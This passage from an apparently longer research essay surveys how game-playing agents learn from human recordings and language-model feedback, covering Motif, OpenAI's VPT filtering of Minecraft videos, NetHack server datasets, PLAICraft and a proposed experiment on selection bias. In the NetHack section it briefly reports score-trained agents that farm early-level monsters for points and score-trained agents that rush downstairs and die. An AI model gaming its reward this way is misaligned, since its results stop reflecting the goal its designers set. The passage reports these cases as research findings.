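### A prompt in place of the count

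Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues later compared Motif's approach, asking a language model for preferences between two observations, with three other ways of getting a reward from the model: asking for a number, asking for reward code, and measuring similarity to a description of the goal. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) tested the four methods on web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm, with no reward from the tasks themselves. Preferences were the only method that worked in all four. Asking for a number did almost as well on the easy web tasks, but the gap was much wider on NetHack.

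The researchers also tested whether the prompt could replace the count. They showed the language model two sequences of messages instead of two single messages, and the prompt told it to avoid sequences full of repetition. The agent trained this way did about as well on NetHack as one with the count. Performance collapsed unless the researchers both collected new preferences during training and let the reward depend on several past messages.

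The experiment shows that a preference for variety can come from words, but the researchers had to ask for it. It doesn't show that Llama would have preferred variety based only on what people write about NetHack.

A test with Wordle shows more directly that the language model relies on remembered rules when it judges play. The researchers changed the meaning of the game's colours and called the result Eldrow. The model's preferences agreed almost perfectly with good play in Wordle but very poorly in Eldrow. NetHack also has many variants with altered rules, and rewards based on the model's memory would presumably get worse in those too.

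### NetHack agents in 2026

The tasks in these studies cover only the beginning of the game. The third and fourth levels are a small part of a dungeon with more than 50, and Zheng and colleagues note that their agents met only a small fraction of NetHack's possible messages. None of the learning agents in these studies came close to winning. *MaestroMotif*, a 2025 successor from some of the same researchers, uses AI feedback to design separate skills. ONI uses MaestroMotif's game settings, which add shortcuts for eating, drinking potions and casting spells.

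In the 2024 comparison, Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model play directly. They gave GPT-4o, then a leading model, examples of play and had it criticise and revise its own choices. It still did badly at NetHack, while agents trained on preferences from the smaller Llama 3 did much better. They also tested whether a language model could predict the next observation after an action. It was right 65% of the time on the web tasks and 0% on NetHack. A model can apparently identify a staircase as useful even if it can't predict what a key press will do.

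GPT-4o is more than two years old, and language models have improved greatly since, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a 2026 model could play. The argument for using a language model as a judge instead of a player would weaken if newer models could play NetHack well, though running one at every step would still take far more computation than running a small trained agent.

*AI Finds A Way*, from August 2026, still describes winning NetHack as so rare that a reward for winning alone gives a learning agent nothing to learn from, although the studies it cites for the game's difficulty date from 2020 and 2022. Researchers therefore commonly use the score as the reward, but this can encourage behaviour that gets a player no closer to the Amulet. Dharna and colleagues recount that many of the high-scoring agents in a 2021 NetHack competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill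 monsters there repeatedly. The score-trained agent in Motif's experiments instead rushed downstairs and died.

Motif's count would discourage the first of these habits, since killing the same kinds of monster soon stops earning reward. The messages it rewards most mark many of the small steps that a careful beginner takes, but they come from the first few levels. These experiments could not test whether a language model's memory of strategy guides would help further down, where the standard route and the ascension kit matter, because their agents did not get that far.

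## Experiments that change which recordings an agent learns from

A researcher could test how players' choices affect an agent by keeping the training method fixed and changing only the recordings. Klissarov and colleagues did something similar when they removed the high-scoring games from Motif's data, but a program had played those games. The closest experiments with human recordings train agents to copy players and involve no reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about rewards.

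### How OpenAI cut 270,000 hours of Minecraft to 70,000

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained an agent at OpenAI to predict a player's next key presses and mouse movements from the frames so far. VPT is a policy, not a reward, although it later became the starting point for reinforcement learning. Its results are out of date as a measure of what agents can do, but researchers still build on it. STEVE-1, for instance, extends VPT to take written instructions.

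The researchers searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival longplay", "minecraft gameplay no webcam" and "minecraft survival for beginners". They then rejected videos whose title or description contained words such as "timelapse", "multiplayer", "skyblock" or "animation". This left about 270,000 hours of video.

Next, the researchers filtered the videos by their images. Five workers sorted 8,800 frames into clean survival play, survival play with an overlay (a face camera, a logo, a subscribe button), and everything else. A classifier trained on these labels checked three frames per second of video. The researchers kept videos that were at least 80% clean and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds or more, about 70,000 hours in total.

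Baker and colleagues wanted footage that looked like the game their agent would play, but their filter must have changed the content too. It rejected creative mode, where players have unlimited blocks and build many of the giant castles seen on YouTube. Rejecting "timelapse" videos removed sped-up building. The filter also rejected face cameras and subscribe buttons, which are more common on channels chasing an audience. The remaining footage is probably plainer than MineDojo's, which went through no such test, though Baker and colleagues did not measure this.

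In the recordings used for *Video PreTraining*, players press nothing on 35% of frames, and early models that copied them often pressed nothing on 95% or more. Removing the idle frames from the training data raised all the crafting rates. Removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing every one, so a few pauses seem to help. *NitroGen* ran into the same problem four years later.

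### Working out the key presses

To infer the key presses in the online videos, Baker and colleagues first needed examples where the key presses were known, so they paid people to play while a program recorded the screen and the controls. They advertised on a freelancing site, hired ten applicants at random for $20 an hour, and at first asked only for normal survival play.

A model trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings looks at 128 frames and infers the action at each one. It can use the frames after an action as well as those before, which makes its task much easier than the agent's. For example, a block that has just vanished shows that the player was digging. The model inferred 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings it was not trained on. Training it on about 100 hours of recordings, or $2,000 worth, would have produced an agent nearly as good.

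An agent trained on the 70,000 hours of recordings, labeled with the inferred key presses, chopped trees, made planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players, and did not progress further in the tech tree.

Uploaded and paid play also seem to differ. After seven passes through the online videos, the model's error on the paid recordings began to rise, while its error on unseen online videos kept falling. Baker and colleagues suggest that the paid players may play differently or that their footage may look different. They favour the second explanation because the error on general paid play dropped quickly after a little training on paid recordings of house-building. But both sets of paid recordings came from the same pool of people and the same version of the game, so the drop doesn't rule out a difference in how people play.

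### Early-game videos against paid house-building

The comparison that matters most here came next. The researchers took the trained model and continued its training on one of two smaller sets of recordings:

- **Early-game videos.** These were about 3,000 hours from the same online collection. The researchers searched the accompanying text for phrases such as "episode 1", "new world" and "from scratch", and kept the first five minutes of each video.
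- **Paid house-building.** These were about 420 hours in which paid players had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand, with wooden or stone tools at most. They cost about $8,000.

The table shows how the resulting agents compared with the model before this extra training.

| | Early-game videos | Paid house-building |
|---|---|---|
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times |
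| Planks made | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New skills | None | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The left column is a fairly pure test of a dataset filter, because the model had already trained on all of those videos and the extra training only gave them more emphasis. This made the agent several times better at things it could already do but taught it nothing new.

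Paid recordings did better than uploads in the right column, but too many things changed at once to tell why. The paid recordings had true key presses instead of inferred ones, and they came from the same version of the game used for testing. The players had a task that required wood and tools, and many spent the first two minutes making a pickaxe and stone tools, whereas a YouTuber may spend the first minutes of a first episode greeting viewers. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, and none of them concerns which uploads were selected.

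The 213-fold increase is also odd. If it is relative to the same hourly rate of 0.19, the agent was making about 40 crafting tables an hour, more than seven times as many as the paid players, though one table is enough for most purposes. Either the agent had picked up a habit of making them, or the two figures have different baselines.

Baker and colleagues published no count of houses built, so their results don't show whether house-building recordings produced an agent that builds houses. When they instructed a related model with the sentence "I'm going to make a house", they saw no convincing steps towards building one.

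An agent trained only on the house-building recordings did far worse than one that was first trained on the online videos. Agents made stone tools only when that earlier training had used the full 70,000 hours.

### The ranking reversed under reinforcement learning

The researchers then trained agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They wrote the reward by hand, working backwards from the pickaxe through everything it requires, so the reward follows the standard route. Agents get 1/11 of a point for each of the first eleven pieces of cobblestone, 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8/3 for a diamond.

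An agent that started from random play learned almost nothing. One that started from the general VPT model learned every step up to making furnaces but never smelted iron. The agent that started from the early-game version made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12%, respectively.

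In a preliminary test with slightly different settings, Baker and colleagues compared the early-game and house-building versions as starting points. The house-building version led at first, but after 800,000 episodes the early-game version overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron. Its final reward was only slightly higher, and each result comes from a single training run.

The recordings that improved crafting most were the worse preparation for a long task. One possible reason is that the house-building rules allowed no tools beyond stone, so extra training on those recordings pushed the agent away from whatever it had learned about iron from the wider collection. But this explanation is a guess, because five minutes of early play can't contain much smelting either.

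During this stage the recordings also acted on the agent in a way that resembles a reward. The researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the copied behaviour:

$$L=\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{copy}},\,\pi)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, π<sub>copy</sub> is the frozen policy it started from, and KL again measures how much they differ. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 updates, ending at about 0.03. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only the four items it could already get (logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables), probably because it forgot its other skills before they had earned any reward. Uploaders' habits therefore influenced the agent through most of its training, though less and less.

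### When the usual order beats the instruction

Another VPT experiment tested whether players' speech could steer the agent. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions. The researchers trained a smaller VPT model on the frames together with the speech from each 30-second stretch. They then gave it their own sentences and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes for each one.

The sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" produced more seeds, "I'm going to chop wood" produced more logs, and sentences about digging produced more dirt. These are among the most ordinary tasks in Minecraft, and players evidently talk about them enough for a model to learn some connection between the words and the act. Sentences about picking flowers and hunting animals had no such effect.

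When the agent was told in text to craft a wooden pickaxe but had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Baker and colleagues think the model followed what players usually craft next. This agent was trained to copy players, but a reward that scores how typical an agent's play is would presumably also favor the usual route over an explicit request.

### A server that keeps every game

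The public server nethack.alt.org tries to record every NetHack game played on it, so players don't choose which games are kept. *Dungeons and Data* turned the server's recordings from 2009 to 2020 into the NetHack Learning Dataset, which contains 1,511,228 games by 48,454 people.

The share of wins is 1.46%, or about 22,000 games. The rest ended with the character dead or the player giving up, apart from a few who left the dungeon without the Amulet. The files list how each game ended, but the published breakdown covers achievements, not causes of death:

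| Achievement | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Finished Sokoban | 5.93% |
| Entered Gehennom, the lower part of the dungeon | 2.06% |
| Got the Amulet of Yendor | 1.60% |
| Won | 1.46% |

About nine in ten players who got the Amulet went on to win. The median score was 836, well below the 2,000 points needed to leave the beginner rank. A collection of only the games players were proud of would have a much higher median.

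Some selection remains in the dataset. The researchers dropped unfinished games and games that players abandoned within ten turns, usually because they disliked their starting equipment. They also dropped players with highly offensive names, who were mostly weak, and one game that lasted so long that its turn counter overflowed and went negative. Küttler and colleagues put the server's archive at over five million games in 2020, so the dataset covers a minority of it, though part of the difference may be because a game that a player saves and resumes fills several files. The players had also sought out a NetHack server, which most people who try the game never do.

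Survival also affects what a model learns from, because characters who die early leave short recordings. The median game has 1,724 recorded steps, but the average is about 6,500, and most of the recorded steps come from medium- to high-scoring games. Unless researchers choose to weight the games equally, a model trained on every frame learns from much better play than a person would see by picking games at random.

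*Dungeons and Data* also contains about 110,000 games by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a 2021 competition. Training the same kind of agent with each set of recordings gave these average scores:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 868 ± 200 |
| With AutoAscend's games | 1,282 ± 275 |
| With the human games | 884 ± 117 |

The human games added almost nothing, but this is weak evidence about how human play compares with a program's play as training data. AutoAscend's recordings include its key presses. For the human games, the researchers inferred the key presses with a model trained on random play, which covers only a tiny part of what people do in NetHack. VPT avoided this problem by paying competent players for the labelled recordings used to train its inference model.

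### Minecraft sessions that players did not pick

In Minecraft, *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a server log. Volunteers played for free in a web browser, in one shared world that has run for two years. Software on the remote machine recorded the screen, the sound, the player's microphone, the keyboard and the mouse, then uploaded everything when the session ended. Players had no assigned task and could not choose which minutes to keep. The recordings include someone killing the Ender dragon, but also theft, wandering and the exploitation of server bugs.

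By the latest count, 18,117 people had played for 13,300 hours. The median participant played one session of about four minutes, and 85% played for less than half an hour in total. He and colleagues released only the recordings of people with at least five hours, which left 232 players (1.3%) and 5,525 hours (42%). This removed most of the first-time visitors, and probably much of the clumsy play that uploaded videos also lack.

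Recruitment also affected who played. Players came through posters, Google ads, YouTube and TikTok, the research team, and university courses that gave extra credit for playing. The students were mostly beginners and did not stay long, so few of them can have reached five hours.

The selection of what gets narrated works differently here because the microphone was always on and the researchers rewarded players for talking. A language model rated how much each player interacted with others, and sociable players earned extra time to play alone. Players have less reason to entertain a teammate than to entertain subscribers, but they still don't mention every block they dig.

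Because the recordings keep speech, screen and key presses on one clock, a researcher could find every stretch of digging and count how many times the player mentioned it. The contrastive reward depends on how often players name what they are doing, and this count would give a first estimate of that rate, at least for multiplayer chat.

The other alternative is to pay people to record set tasks. The BASALT competition used human judges and four Minecraft tasks with no automatic test: finding a cave, making a waterfall, penning up animals and building a house in a village. Its dataset consists of recordings of people doing those tasks on request. The recordings aren't limited to results that players were proud enough to share, but the organisers chose the tasks, so they don't show what players would choose to do themselves, such as stopping to farm.

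The sources compare as follows:

| Recordings | What players had to do | Selection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Online videos in VPT | Nothing | Uploading, editing, search terms, the picture filter |
| Paid play in VPT | Play normally, or do a set task | Who answers a job advert, and the task |
| NetHack server games | Nothing | Who uses the server; long games fill most of the frames |
| BASALT recordings | One of four tasks | The choice of tasks |
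| PLAICraft | Play as usual and talk | Who volunteers, and who stays for five hours |

### What newer models' makers say about skew

In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) trained one model to copy players across many Roblox and old MS-DOS games, using both public videos and paid players' recordings with key presses. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, picked the public videos by title, description, topic and thumbnail, then cut out introductions and other scenes without gameplay.

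One version of the agent trained on all the paid recordings, one on a tenth of them, and one on that tenth plus public videos with inferred key presses. Each was measured by its perplexity on unseen paid recordings, where 1 would be a perfect prediction of the player's actions. The version trained on the tenth alone reached 1.40 before it began to overfit. Adding public videos lowered this to 1.08, and the version trained on the full paid set did slightly better.

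Public videos therefore help to predict what paid players do, so the two kinds of play can't be extremely different. This is a weak test of whether uploaders show a skewed sample of play, though, because almost any extra gameplay would help a model that has too little data, and a low average error can hide bad predictions in rare situations. Yue and colleagues discuss a technical gap between their training videos and the live game, but they don't discuss whether the sample is skewed. The videos were compressed and the live game was not, and two programs resized the picture differently.

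*Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, from August 2026, discusses skew in recordings made for the study. The data is 25,000 frames, or about 21 minutes, of human driving in Trackmania. For every sixth frame, a vision-language model estimated a separate probability that the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. These probabilities were turned into three rewards, and the agent learned to drive according to how much of each reward the researchers requested.

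The agent was weakest on crashes. In the test drives, the car touched a barrier about a tenth of the time, and the agent's own estimates of barrier hits reached F1 scores of only 26% and 13%, against 96% for moving forward. The low scores are partly due to resolution, because a hit may last only a few frames. The researchers also blame the rarity of crashes in the data, and stress that having a model label the recordings doesn't make crashes more common in them.

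The agent also had trouble following requests about driving style. It spent 43% of its time in the middle when told to seek it and 37% when told to avoid it. A version that simply copied the human drivers, with no request, spent 45% of its time there, so asking the agent to seek the middle did not increase its time there. Nobody had told the drivers to stay in or out of the middle, so one style may have been rarer in the recordings.

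The proposed remedy is to record a half-trained agent playing, mistakes included, and have the vision-language model label the recordings. These would include situations that competent players rarely record. They should also help with the jerky beginner's play that MineCLIP handled poorly, provided the labelling model can judge such play.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained the same reward model separately on uploaded, server-logged and paid play, then compared the resulting agents on ordinary and spectacular tasks. Much of the material for this comparison exists. MineDojo lists uploaded videos, PLAICraft has complete sessions, and OpenAI released the recordings it paid for.

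Throwing the three together would repeat the confusion in the VPT comparison. PLAICraft's players used a newer version of Minecraft with fancier lighting, and a reward model might just learn which look matches the test. A better design would start with people who already make Minecraft videos. Software would record everything they play for some months, and the researchers would note which minutes ended up online. They could then train the same reward model on equal amounts of four kinds of footage:

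1. a random sample of all the play;
2. the raw footage of the minutes that the players published;
3. the published videos, with their cuts and speed changes;
4. play by the same people on paid, assigned tasks.

All three kinds of footage would have the same players and game appearance, so comparing the first with the second would isolate upload selection, and comparing the second with the third would isolate editing. For a contrastive model, the researchers should train each version twice, once with the player's own words and once with captions from a vision-language model that describes every clip. The difference between the two training runs would show how much narration selection matters.

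The tasks in each pair need to differ in how noteworthy they are and in little else. Shearing a white sheep and shearing a pink one take the same actions, but a wild pink sheep is rare enough to be worth a video. The same goes for milking an ordinary cow and a mooshroom, a rare red cow covered in mushrooms. For mining, an agent could start with the right pickaxe a few steps from either a lone outcrop of stone or a lone diamond ore. Training agents on the true success signal first would show whether the two tasks in each pair are equally hard.

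A bias towards feats would show up as a changed gap within the pairs, with agents trained on published footage doing relatively better on the pink sheep than agents trained on the random sample. If published footage lowers success on both sheep alike, it is just worse training data. If the argument that upload rates cancel holds for real models, the gap should be larger with a likelihood reward than with a contrastive one.

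Before training any agents, the researchers could record a hundred successes and a hundred failures per task and check how well each reward model separates them. This takes much less compute than training agents. MineCLIP's cow-milking runs had a spread of 37 points, and by the usual rule of thumb, detecting a 20-point difference against that spread takes about 55 runs per group. Fan and colleagues had three. Tasks with a spread of 7 points would need only a handful.

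A smaller version of the experiment could use existing NetHack data. Since the archive keeps nearly every finished game, researchers could select games as an uploader might. They would train the progress reward of Bruce and colleagues on a random sample of games, then on only the wins, then on only the games with a rare achievement, using the same number of frames each time. The ordinary tasks could be eating before the character starves and resting until it has healed, and the spectacular one could be winning the prize in Sokoban. This version would leave out commentary and editing, and the simulated uploads would only be the researchers' guess at what players like to show off.
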